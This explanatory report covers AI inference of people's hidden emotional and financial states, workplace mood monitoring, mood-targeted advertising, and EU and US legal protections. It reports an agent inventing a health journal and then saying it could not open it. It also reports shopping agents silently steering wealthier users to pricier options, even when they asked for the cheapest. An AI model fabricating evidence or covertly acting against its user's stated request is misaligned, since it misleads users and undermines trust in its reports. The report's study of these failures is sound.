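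In made-up conversations where a user's preference gradually reverses, Zhong and colleagues' full system reached 84% accuracy. Without the stage that holds uncertain guesses, it levelled off at 72%. They designed this test themselves, but their system also had the best overall scores on several established tests.

The safeguard depends on how the model rates supporting evidence. Suppose the guess that Ruth is overloaded starts at a confidence of 0.55, and the model gives the cancelled dinner, the voice note and the party photo a strength of 0.3 each. The confidence rises to 0.69, 0.78 and then 0.85, so the system relabels the guess as a fact on Saturday. But all three records would be about as likely if she were not overloaded, so they should not have raised the confidence at all. After the system promotes a guess to a fact, it can lower the confidence but never relabels the note as a guess.

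Kim and colleagues use a stricter separation. Their system keeps unconfirmed inferences in a buffer that the model making predictions about the user never reads. A second model manages the buffer and decides when an inference has enough support to enter the user's profile. Removing the buffer lowered performance on almost every measure. They tested the system on tasks such as predicting book ratings, where the user's next rating soon shows whether an inference was right. A guess about Ruth's stress gets no such correction unless she says how she feels.

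### Declining to answer

A system can also say that the records do not settle the question. Suppose that a wrong statement does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good. Making the statement is worthwhile on average only if its probability of being right is above

*c* / (1 + *c*)

If a false claim that Ruth is highly stressed does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the system should make the claim only when its probability is at least 75%. In the earlier example, the late email alone gave a probability of 33%. The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable, and a system that builds one guess on another will overstate them.

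Most tests give models little reason to decline to answer. In *LifeBench*, only 30 of the 2,003 questions have no answer in the records, so a system that always guesses loses at most 1.5 percentage points. MemOS tried to answer nearly everything and came first overall. Hindsight declined more often and did better on the unanswerable questions but came second, so a developer choosing between them by total score would pick the system that guesses more.

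An agent that answers when it should decline can also produce false evidence. In Yang and colleagues' study, one agent based on GPT-5.2 was asked about the owner's weekly health routine. It cited a health journal that did not exist, then reported that it could not open the file. A reader would reasonably conclude that the journal existed.

### Asking the person

When the records have several plausible explanations, the person can often say which is true. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* using Tempo, a system that infers people's long-term goals from screenshots of their computer use. Fourteen people answered twelve questions about their roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities, without stating their goals, and then ran Tempo for a week.

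With these answers, participants gave 87% of the inferred goals a positive rating for matching their priorities, compared with 73% without the answers. Ratings of factual accuracy hardly changed (80% and 79%). This would make sense if the screenshots already showed what people were doing but not why it mattered to them. The study was small and, like the Priva-See study, did not ask participants to rate statements written about someone else.

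Participants could also correct the results by rewriting, removing or merging goals, or by moving the activities beneath them, and the system had to follow these changes in later rounds. This stops one wrong note from shaping the next. If Ruth changed "overloaded at work" to "enjoying the new account", the system would have to interpret later emails in light of that change.

Asking people questions also has problems. Tempo sometimes gave people's initial answers too much weight, and one participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer." Several participants accepted validating goals without checking the evidence. Others behaved differently because the system was monitoring them. One worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp.

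People may also recognise that a guess is wrong without knowing the right answer. One participant wanted the system to offer a few alternatives to choose from. Sapkota and colleagues suggest raising questions only when goals conflict or the system is uncertain, since nobody will review every inference. For many purposes, the system can ask a question that doesn't require people to disclose their feelings. For example, an assistant that infers that Ruth may be overloaded could ask whether she wants more time for the Harlow account.

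## Who uses inferred states, and who is harmed

An assistant that asks Ruth whether she wants more time for the Harlow account is using a guess about her to help her. Her manager Paul could use the same guess to give the next large account to someone else, and an advertiser could use it to sell her sleeping pills. Some uses of this kind already appear in companies' products and policies. Others appear only in patent filings, which describe ideas a company may not have put into use.

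### Assistants connected to people's accounts

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can work inside a person's email, calendar and other accounts. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 and called them "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. A dot works across whichever apps its owner connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). When OpenAI announced a wider release in December, it promised in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots would learn what matters to their owners and "find ways to help before you ask".

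The company's examples need little or no guessing about feelings. A dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill, spot a clash in a volunteer rota, or find that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper and prepare a refund request. Bills, dates and prices are explicit facts, so Ruth could get her $300 back without the dot inferring her mood. OpenAI has not published figures on how often dots succeed at such tasks, but language models extract explicit facts well enough to make the examples believable.

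There is less evidence that guesses about hidden states make an assistant more useful. The people who tried Tempo, which infers goals from screenshots, mostly agreed with its inferences, but the study did not measure whether these inferences led to better help.

Assistants are also gaining access to more traces. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. By contrast, Apple's software handles requests on the user's device where it can, and sends harder ones to a system that, according to Apple, uses the data only to answer the request. This limits how much of a person's history Apple can keep, and therefore how far its assistant can adapt to that person over time.

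### Google's new exception for advertising

Until 16 October 2026, Google's privacy policy ruled out personalised ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The new wording, which Ghedin (2026) compares with the old in *Blink and you missed it*, makes an exception for people who choose to share this data with other Google services that show personalised ads. One way to do this is to turn on Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets Google Search and the Gemini assistant draw on a person's email and photos. The exception does not apply by default, as Sood (2026) explains in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*.

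Google says it will not base ads directly on anyone's inbox or photo library. However, according to a Google help page quoted in *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails and photos to personalise what people see. The page adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads". What a model infers from someone's email could therefore affect which ads they see, even if the advertiser never sees the email.

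Google's example also relies on an explicit fact, a hotel booking that leads to suggestions for things to do nearby. The company says it does not personalise ads by sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health. A diagnosis of depression would clearly fall under health, but a guess that someone is overworked or lonely would do so less clearly.

People who connect their email agree to let Google use it for more than ads. According to the same help page, when people use Search, Google trains its models on summaries, excerpts and inferences from relevant emails. The summary of a short email may be the email itself. Human reviewers also see some of the data. Sood adds that information already saved in a user's Search history may remain after the user disconnects Gmail or deletes the original email.

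Axios reports that Meta can also use conversations with its assistant to personalise content and ads across its services. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about some sensitive subjects, such as health, politics and religion, to target ads.

### Mood monitoring at work

Employers already hold many of their employees' digital traces. Privacy International's *WFH* describes features of Microsoft's Office 365 that can give an employer access to everything staff write and do on Microsoft's services without the staff's knowledge. The Irish Times (2026) cites a figure from the consulting firm Gartner that nearly two-thirds of large American companies monitor their employees in some way. That figure covers everything from location tracking to screenshots, so it does not show how many employers try to detect moods.

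Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* describes several products that try to infer emotional states, or come close to doing so. The Irish Times also mentions Imentiv AI, a start-up that offers to analyse job candidates.

| Product or user | What the software analyses | What it is meant to detect |
|---|---|---|
| MorphCast, which works with Zoom | Participants in video meetings | Emotions in real time |
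| Aware, which works with Slack | Employees' chats | "Sentiment and toxicity" |
| MetLife | Call-centre agents' voices | Energy, pace and tone |
| Burger King's headset, Patty | Drive-through workers' speech | Friendliness |
| Imentiv AI | Job candidates' faces and voices | Emotions |

These products don't all depend on hidden states. Patty tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), and those words can be heard directly in a recording. MetLife's software shows agents a coffee cup on the screen when they sound tired. If the aim is to stop customers hearing a tired voice, how the agent sounds matters, and outside listeners can judge that. Software for job interviews is harder to defend. A candidate who is nervous in an interview may be calm at work, so even a correct reading would be weak evidence of how well that person would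 do the job.

Other ideas were still experimental when they were reported. An executive at the office company WeWork once suggested using cameras and microphones to track people's moods. The company had a prototype that gave an uncomfortable smile a high score for happiness, but it never came into wide use. Fortune (2024) reported that engineers at Framery, which makes office phone booths, were experimenting with furniture that tracks heart rate and breathing. Framery said it wanted to reduce burnout.

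Companies have also sought patents on systems that go further. ITPro's *Microsoft patents tech to combat employee stress* describes a system that would use data from wearable devices to calculate an "anxiety score" while employees wrote emails or attended meetings, and suggest a break if they became stressed. A Meta filing published in July 2026 covers a wearable that would record its owner's voice and surroundings all day and analyse their mood. The stated purpose is to adapt workouts to how the wearer feels, according to 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions*.

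Meta says a patent filing is not evidence that a product is coming, according to eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions*. That is fair, since companies never sell most of what they patent. But the idea is not far-fetched, since Amazon tried something similar and abandoned it in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026).

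### What workers think of it

Surveys suggest that most people dislike having their emotional and social states inferred. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Pew Research Center, 2023) found that about seven in ten American adults surveyed opposed employers' using facial recognition to analyse workers' expressions. Most respondents had probably never encountered such software, so their answers reflect how they imagined it.

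*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analyses written answers from 395 American adults about what they would gain or lose if an employer inferred their emotions. Some thought this could help an employer look after their well-being or reduce bias, but worries about their health, their jobs and stigma outweighed these hopes. Some expected to fake the right emotions for the software, and others said they might quit.

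The software also becomes less accurate if employees act cheerful for it. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies interviewed by The Irish Times, thinks employers would meet less resistance if they involved workers in the decision. He sees a possible use for cameras that track expressions, as long as nobody uses them for "negative feedback".

### When the guess is right

Suppose software correctly infers that Ruth dreads the Harlow account and reports this to Paul. She hadn't told him because he has a say in her promotion, and she may have hoped to get used to the work or to raise the matter after a success. The correct inference takes away her choice of whether, when and how to tell him. She can't honestly deny it, and Paul may not mention that he knows.

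People can cause this harm without bad intentions. Paul might lighten Ruth's workload out of kindness, but she might have preferred to keep the account. The harm can also occur without anyone stating the guess. The *InferPriv* tests showed that an assistant's requests can reveal a condition it never names, so a hotel may learn something its guest did not want to share.

### When the guess is wrong

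A wrong guess can be harder to deal with because the person may never learn of it. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023), a study of patents, warns that the technology's failures can be invisible, influence high-stakes decisions and worsen inequality. Software could easily make such mistakes. WeWork's prototype would have rated an employee who forced a smile above one who was happily absorbed in a spreadsheet.

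Some decisions also prevent anyone from discovering that the inference was wrong. If Paul gives the next account to a colleague because a program has marked Ruth as overloaded, he never sees how she would have handled it. If the colleague does well, the decision looks sensible. An employer that rejects a candidate for seeming anxious never learns how that candidate would have performed. The employer could use the software for years without noticing that it was no better than chance.

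This may be one reason there are few documented cases of people losing a job or a promotion because of a wrong guess about their mood. It makes the harm hard to measure, and it means that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a system works.

### Timing an offer

An advertiser may care more about when someone is upset than about who is usually anxious. People who feel low or exhausted may accept an offer that they would refuse on a better day. Targeting ads by mood is an older idea than language models. A 2012 Microsoft patent filing, which Biometric Update reported on, described a system that would let advertisers choose people by their mood and how long it had lasted, such as "happy for one hour".

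In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff told an advertiser that the company could identify when teenagers and young adults felt stressed, anxious or like failures. Facebook replied that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and was meant to show marketers how people express themselves. It said that nobody had used it to target ads, and that the company offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. The document is good evidence that some staff saw commercial value in young people's low moods, but it is not good evidence that Facebook ever timed ads to reach people in those moods.

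A conversational assistant could do this more easily than a social network, because people tell it about their worries and it can make an offer in the same conversation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Axios that without strong privacy protections, companies would find it hard to resist making money from what they know. Axios also reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring advertising on their chatbots.

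### Why a weak guess can still pay

Momentary moods are among the hardest states to infer, but they can still be useful to advertisers, who don't have to be right about each person. In the earlier example, 20% of staff are highly stressed, and a late email raises the probability to 33%. Suppose an ad for a relaxation app costs 1p per view and each sale brings in £7 before advertising costs. Three in every 1,000 highly stressed people who see the ad buy the app, compared with one in every 1,000 others.

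| Audience | Share who are highly stressed | Sales per million views | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 20% | 1,400 | £200 loss |
| Staff who sent a late email | 33% | 1,667 | £1,667 profit |

With these invented figures, using the late email to target the ad turns a small loss into a profit, even though two-thirds of the people who see the targeted ad are not highly stressed. The ad is profitable whenever the probability that a viewer is highly stressed exceeds about 21%. The threshold was 75% for a decision in which a wrong claim does three times as much harm as a right one does good. The same guess about Ruth is therefore good enough for selling her an app but not for taking her off an account.

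Advertisers can also test whether their targeting works by comparing sales between two audiences, without knowing how anyone felt. Paul has no such test for a decision about one employee. An advertiser who wastes an ad loses a penny, but if Paul makes the wrong decision about the account, Ruth loses a chance at promotion and Paul may lose nothing.

Targeted advertising can do more harm when a guess about someone is right than when it is wrong. If an ad offers an expensive loan to people who seem desperate for money, someone who isn't desperate will probably ignore it. The advertiser makes its money from people who are desperate, and they suffer most of the harm.

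### An experiment with personal shopping agents

A personal agent is supposed to act for its user, but it may use what it knows in ways the user would not want. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 13 language models shop for 32 invented people. The agents earned no commission, and nobody told them to consider what a user could afford, so any conflict with the user's interests came from the models' own tendencies.

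Half of the invented users were wealthy and half were in financial difficulty. The researchers balanced the two groups on job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, and called everyone Alex. The agents searched the same 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five. They did the same with 200 health insurance plans and 200 doctoral programmes in computer science. The requests gave no hint of income. The main measure was

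gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to users in financial difficulty

Some agents could look up a profile of the user, while others had only an inbox of ten emails, two of them about the user's finances. The table shows the gap for flights, averaged over four types of request: any flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight, and a flight under $200.

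| What the agent could see | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the subject lines of the emails | $0 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Any two emails | $149 | $248 | $175 |
| All ten emails | $41 | $59 | $91 |
| The user's profile | $92 | $198 | $177 |
| The profile without financial information | −$1 | $4 | $17 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with enough valid results. The insurance Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthier users cost $284 a month more than what it recommended to others. The price gap for flights was larger with two emails than with ten, possibly because agents opened the most revealing ones first. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that later emails diluted the impression of wealth.

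In emails with the subject line "Your Annual Tax Filing", a wealthy user had capital gains of $847,000 and a poorer one had wages of $31,400. In the terms used for Ruth's records, these are close to explicit facts, so the experiment shows what an agent may do with a conclusion about its user but doesn't measure how well it can detect a hidden state. An agent might also change its recommendations if it concluded that its user was lonely or exhausted, but the researchers did not test that.

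A higher price is not always against the user's interests, since wealthy people may prefer a more comfortable seat. The agents failed most clearly when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, while the gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Users would have had little reason to suspect that the agents had weighed price against anything else, since the agents seldom mentioned it. Setting a limit in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

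The same knowledge may have helped some users. Agents with personal information recommended flights to people in financial difficulty that were $51 cheaper on average than those recommended by agents that knew nothing about the user. For wealthy users, the flights were $85 more expensive. Someone short of money might welcome getting cheaper options without having to explain their situation. A cheaper insurance plan is less clearly helpful. Wealthier users tended to get plans with lower deductibles and broader cover, but a poor person with a chronic illness might need those more.

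Hiding the financial part of the profile almost removed the gap, but this may work less well outside the study. The researchers had balanced the two groups, so a user's job and neighbourhood gave no clue to the user's wealth. In real life they do, so an agent could often work out what the user had hidden. Hiding other information sometimes widened the gap. For example, hiding users' jobs from GPT-5.5 raised its gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month.

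Real users would mostly fall between the two extremes in this test, and their inboxes contain far more than ten emails, so typical gaps would probably be smaller. The test also did not include the newest models. But these agents were not set up to sell anything, and a company that earned money from its agent's recommendations would have an incentive to keep or strengthen such a tendency.

### People who appear in someone else's records

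Ruth can decide whether to connect her inbox to an assistant, but her friend Dina has no say in whether it reads the emails she sent Ruth. If Dina wrote about trouble in her marriage, the assistant could draw conclusions about her too. Dina would not know about these conclusions and could not correct them, and they would be based only on what she had told one friend. Google's new exception depends only on the account holder's choice, although other people write much of what is in anyone's inbox.

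Private archives contain a great deal of material from or about people other than their owners. The teenagers who donated their Instagram messages had written less than a third of them, and many of Priva-See's statements could have been about someone close to the phone's owner. A wearable like the one in Meta's patent filing would also record anyone talking nearby, including people who had never written to its owner.

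Workplace archives raise the same problem when a company closes. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* quotes a Forbes report on cielo24, a captioning company that sold 13 years of records, including staff chats and emails. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure, which helped arrange the sale, has processed nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered more than $1 million for founders. The buyers want the records to train AI on realistic office work, not to profile the people who wrote them. But those people did not decide on the sale, which included their jokes, complaints and worries.

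SimpleClosure says that it anonymises the records first. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says it is "not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues" in a WIRED report excerpted in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. The tests on forum users support that doubt, since models could still infer personal attributes, and often identities, after anonymisation. An employee who once told a colleague about a divorce could be recognisable in the archive, though neither of them chose to sell it.

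## Legal rules and technical protections

Whether Paul could lawfully use software to detect that Ruth dreads the Harlow account depends on where their firm is and which of her records the software reads. The most specific rules are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose.

### The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data here means personal data that software derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as a facial image. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned the sale and use of AI systems for inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

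In guidelines published that month, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interpreted "workplace" in the ban broadly enough to include job applicants, trainees and the self-employed. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its agents' anger, but it may track its customers'. An employer may also use emotion recognition to train staff, provided the results do not reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job.

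The Commission also interprets "emotions" broadly, but the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Inferring that someone is happy from their smile counts as emotion recognition, but merely detecting the smile does not. These distinctions can be hard to apply because the same evidence, such as a slow, quiet voice, could suggest either tiredness or unhappiness. Software that shows call-centre agents a coffee cup when they sound tired might escape the ban, but it would be banned if it used the same recordings to label them unhappy.

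The exceptions are narrow. The Commission accepts only certified medical devices for therapy. Employers may not monitor general stress levels on health grounds, or use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression. They may measure stress where it creates a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery, but may not use the data to judge that person's performance. EU countries can adopt stricter rules to protect workers.

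### Voice and typing rhythm, but not text

Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from such data, so that its scope is similar to that of the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The guidelines' examples of biometric data include typing rhythm, facial expressions, posture, voice and heartbeat. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover software that infers emotions from written text. The table applies this interpretation to Ruth. The last two rows follow from the Commission's reasoning but are not among its examples.

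| What software might use to infer Ruth's stress at work | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| The rhythm of her typing as she writes to Paul | Yes |
| Her tone of voice in a meeting | Yes |
| Her face in a video call | Yes |
| Her heart rate, measured by a watch | Yes |
| The words of her email to Paul | No |
| A transcript of the meeting | Probably not, because it is text |
| The times of her meetings and emails | Probably not, because they do not describe her body or movements |

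This boundary does not match how well each type of data predicts emotion. In the students' spoken diaries, transcripts predicted contentment much better than vocal measures did, and in the keyboard study, typing speed did not improve predictions. An employer might therefore be able to avoid the ban by deleting the audio of a meeting and analysing the transcript, with little loss of accuracy.

One reason to treat biometric data more strictly is that people can choose their words more easily than they can control their voice or heartbeat. The Act's introductory text also cites the limited reliability of emotion recognition as part of the case for the ban. But that concern applies to text too, since guesses about individuals from everyday messages are also unreliable.

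*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A court could therefore decide that the ban covers text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that software outside the ban can still break other laws.

### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the European Union's AI Act but did not change its definition of emotion recognition or its ban on inferring emotions at work and in education. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026.

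It also postponed the requirements for many high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027. These systems include permitted forms of emotion recognition, such as software that analyses shoppers' faces. The requirements include telling the organisations that use a system how accurate it is. The Act's list of high-risk systems also covers software that allocates work according to personal traits or monitors employees' performance, whether or not it uses biometric data. If Paul used a program that read Ruth's emails to decide who got the next account, its supplier could have to meet these requirements, but not before December 2027.

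Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people they expose to it, according to the European Commission. The Commission's detailed guidelines on this duty apply only after formal adoption, which must wait for translations into all EU languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Because the duty depends on the same definition of emotion recognition, an assistant that infers its user's mood only from text does not have to disclose this under the rule.

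The workplace ban does not apply to advertising, even when an advertiser infers emotions from customers' voices or typing. The Act also bans some harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people. An advertiser that showed people ads for expensive loans when they were in despair might break those rules, but ordinary mood-based advertising might not.

### When an inference counts as sensitive data

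The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers guesses from text as well as from biometric data. A statement about an identifiable person is personal data even if software inferred it and even if it is false. Article 9 gives extra protection to data that reveal, for example, political opinions or religious beliefs, and to data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. An organisation may process these data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

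The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly in three cases.

- *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required some officials' declarations of interests to appear online. The Court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal that person's sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied.
- *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned records of people's visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that Article 9 applies if such records can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else. It does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it.
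- *Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell. The Court held that a customer's order is health data even when the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else.

An inferred diagnosis of depression would therefore be health data, even if it were wrong, but Ruth's reluctance to take on an account probably would not be. Stress is harder to classify because it can mean anything from a busy afternoon to a medical condition. These rulings also do not set a numerical threshold for how strongly a record must suggest a condition. If evidence as weak as a single late email counted as revealing Ruth's health, almost every inbox would be sensitive data.

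In November 2025, a leaked draft of the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would have limited much of Article 9's protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic, which would have excluded many inferences. The Commission left that change out of the proposal it published later that month, but it still proposed narrowing what counts as personal data and adding an exception for some sensitive data left in AI training sets. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

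The AI Act amendments adopted in July 2026 gave companies more scope, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems. They did not narrow the definition of sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR.

### An Italian warning about stress detection

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, applied several of these rules to Myndoor, a start-up near Milan. Employers could buy Myndoor's plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Teams. Employees who chose to turn it on received a stress estimate based on the messages they wrote, along with suggestions for dealing with stress. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), employers could not see individual messages or results.

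However, an employer could ask for a weekly report on its employees' overall stress. Myndoor produced the report only if at least ten employees were using the plug-in that week, and only one company had ever received one. The authority found no evidence that this company could identify anyone from the report. The authority therefore found no violation and imposed no fine.

It nevertheless warned Myndoor that future reports would probably break the law, because it could not rule out that some employers would be able to identify employees from them. The risk depends partly on an employer's size and the make-up of its staff. An invented example shows how an average can reveal one person's score. Suppose a report gives the average stress of ten users as 5.0 out of 10. The next week Ruth turns on the plug-in, and the average for eleven users is 5.4. If the other ten scores have not changed, hers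 must be

11 × 5.4 − 10 × 5.0 = 9.4

Paul would need to know that Ruth had joined, and in practice other people's scores would change too. But in a small office he might know enough to make a good guess. He would not need any calculation if the report showed that everyone was highly stressed.

The authority relied mainly on Italian employment law, which bars employers from collecting information irrelevant to the job, and held that this rule covers workers' emotional states. It added that Italian law reserves preventive health care at work for the occupational doctor. Myndoor had described its purpose as "preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance", which an employer could not lawfully pursue itself.

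The AI Act played a smaller role in the decision than some coverage suggested. The formal warning cites only the GDPR and the Italian data protection code, although PPC Land (2026) reported a warning that the reports would probably violate both the GDPR and the AI Act. The authority did discuss the AI Act's ban in its reasoning, and concluded that employers must not receive information that AI has inferred about their staff. But the plug-in analysed written text, which the Commission places outside the ban, and the decision did not address this.

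The authority approved of the basic design, in which the employer pays for the tool but only the worker sees the result. This approval is easier to reconcile with the Commission's reading of the ban than with a literal one, because if the ban did cover text, its wording would make no exception for workers who volunteer.

In its decision, the authority listed Article 9 among the provisions that the reports might violate, but didn't explain whether inferred stress is health data. It also expressly left open whether Myndoor's stress estimates were scientifically reliable, because it could decide the case without settling that.

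### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that data protection law gives people more control over the data they provide than over the conclusions companies draw from that data. They propose a right that would make reliability central and apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage reputations, or are hard to verify but affect important decisions.

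Before making such an inference, a company would have to justify

- why the data are an acceptable basis for it;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the company's purpose; and
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable.

If a company wanted to sell Paul software that detects stress from work emails and calendars, it would have to justify using private correspondence and letting stress affect who gets an account. It would also need evidence that the software works on new employees, unlike the models in the study of remote workers. Requiring this evidence in advance would be useful because employers may never discover that the software has misjudged someone.

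One objection is that "acceptable" is vague. Paul might think it reasonable to reduce an overloaded employee's work, while Ruth might think it none of his business. Judges and regulators already apply broad terms such as "fair", but companies would be unsure what the rule allows until they had enough decisions to follow. Companies could also object to the cost or say that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold evidence of accuracy, because companies could publish a model's error rates without its code.

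Testing a guess about a hidden state is a harder problem. The best standard is often the person's own report, so a company might have to ask workers how they feel to show that it can infer how they feel. It could test the software on paid volunteers instead, but the results might not apply to another workplace. Even a method that is reliable on average can be wrong about an individual such as Ruth.

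The right to challenge an inference also has little value to people who never learn that the inference was made. Ruth might notice losing an account, but not that she saw an ad because a model inferred she was exhausted. The requirement to justify inferences in advance would help more here, if a regulator checked the justifications.

Existing law offers some protection. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In the *SCHUFA* ruling (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people subject to such decisions have a right to a meaningful explanation of how the company used their data. Many uses of inferred moods fall outside the rules on automated decisions, because a person makes the final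 decision without relying heavily on the inference or because the effect seems minor.

### Rules in the United States

American law regulates inferred emotions mostly through statutes whose main purpose is something else. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company could be acting deceptively if it promised not to infer its users' mental health and then did. The commission would find it harder to challenge a company that had made no such promise.

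The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations at work and questions about disability. It also bars employers from discriminating against people because they wrongly believe those people have an impairment, so it is unusually relevant to false inferences. If Paul dismissed Ruth because software had wrongly labelled her clinically depressed, she might have a claim. If the label were only "unenthusiastic", this law would probably not help her. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies mainly to health-care providers, insurers and companies that work for them, so it would not usually cover an employer or an app that guesses someone's mood.

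Several states go further.

| State law | How it reaches inferred states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Treats inferences that a business uses to profile someone, including "psychological trends", as personal information that the person can ask to see | Many smaller businesses |
| Washington My Health My Data Act | Covers health information that software infers from other data | People acting as employees, and moods unrelated to health |
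| Colorado Privacy Act and its rules | Generally require consent for inferences about sensitive matters such as mental health conditions | People acting as employees, and most ordinary moods |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Requires written permission to collect voiceprints or scans of face geometry, and lets people sue | Emails, chats and typing rhythm |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Requires employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews and obtain consent | Existing employees and written applications |

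California's definition is the broadest of these for hidden states, and it covers employees. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see inferences a business has generated or bought. If Ruth worked for a large Californian company, she could ask whether it had labelled her as overloaded, but the company would not generally need her permission to make that inference. Since January 2026, California has also required businesses to assess the risks of some software that infers workers' abilities, behaviour or health from systematic observation.

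The Washington and Colorado laws are stricter about inferred health conditions, but they do not protect people as employees, even though managers have some of the strongest reasons to want such inferences. Like the EU's workplace ban, the Illinois biometric law does not cover written text. It also regulates the collection of biometric data rather than the inferences drawn from it, so an employer with written permission to scan someone's face could still draw a poor conclusion about whether that person is sad.

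### Processing on the device

Technical measures can prevent some inferences that the law permits and make prohibited ones harder. The simplest measure is to keep both the records and the model on the person's own device. If an assistant running entirely on someone's phone used their calendar to suggest moving a meeting, and sent no data elsewhere, the company that made the assistant would not learn the person's schedule or the model's estimate of their stress.

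A phone's memory limits how capable a model it can run. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes. One with 70 billion, the size of the text model in Priva-See, takes up about 35 gigabytes, more than most phones can hold in working memory. Phones must therefore use smaller models, which tend to be less accurate, or send the harder requests to a server.

*Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) points out further limits of storing personal records on a device. Years of records can outgrow one device, people want the same memory on their phone and laptop, and losing a phone could mean losing the only copy. An assistant that stores its memory on the phone but runs its model elsewhere also has to upload relevant records with each request.

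Processing data on the device does not guarantee privacy from the app itself. As Radway and colleagues note, an app can run a language model on a phone to extract sensitive information. It could read Ruth's messages there and send the company only its guess, "probably overloaded". Privacy therefore depends on whether the app sends its conclusions anywhere, which the phone's owner cannot easily check.

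### Encrypted personal memory

Ordinary encryption protects data mainly from people outside the service. Priva-See encrypted participants' records in transit and in storage, but its models still had to process them unencrypted. A company using the same design could profile its users as thoroughly as it could without encryption.

Opal is designed to protect an assistant's long-term memory from the company that runs the assistant. It uses trusted enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose contents the server's operator should not be able to read or change. The hardware also provides a signed statement of which program is running in the enclave. Several AI companies already use such hardware to answer requests privately. But an enclave's memory is too small and expensive to hold everyone's emails and recordings, so Opal encrypts most of the data and stores it on ordinary disks.

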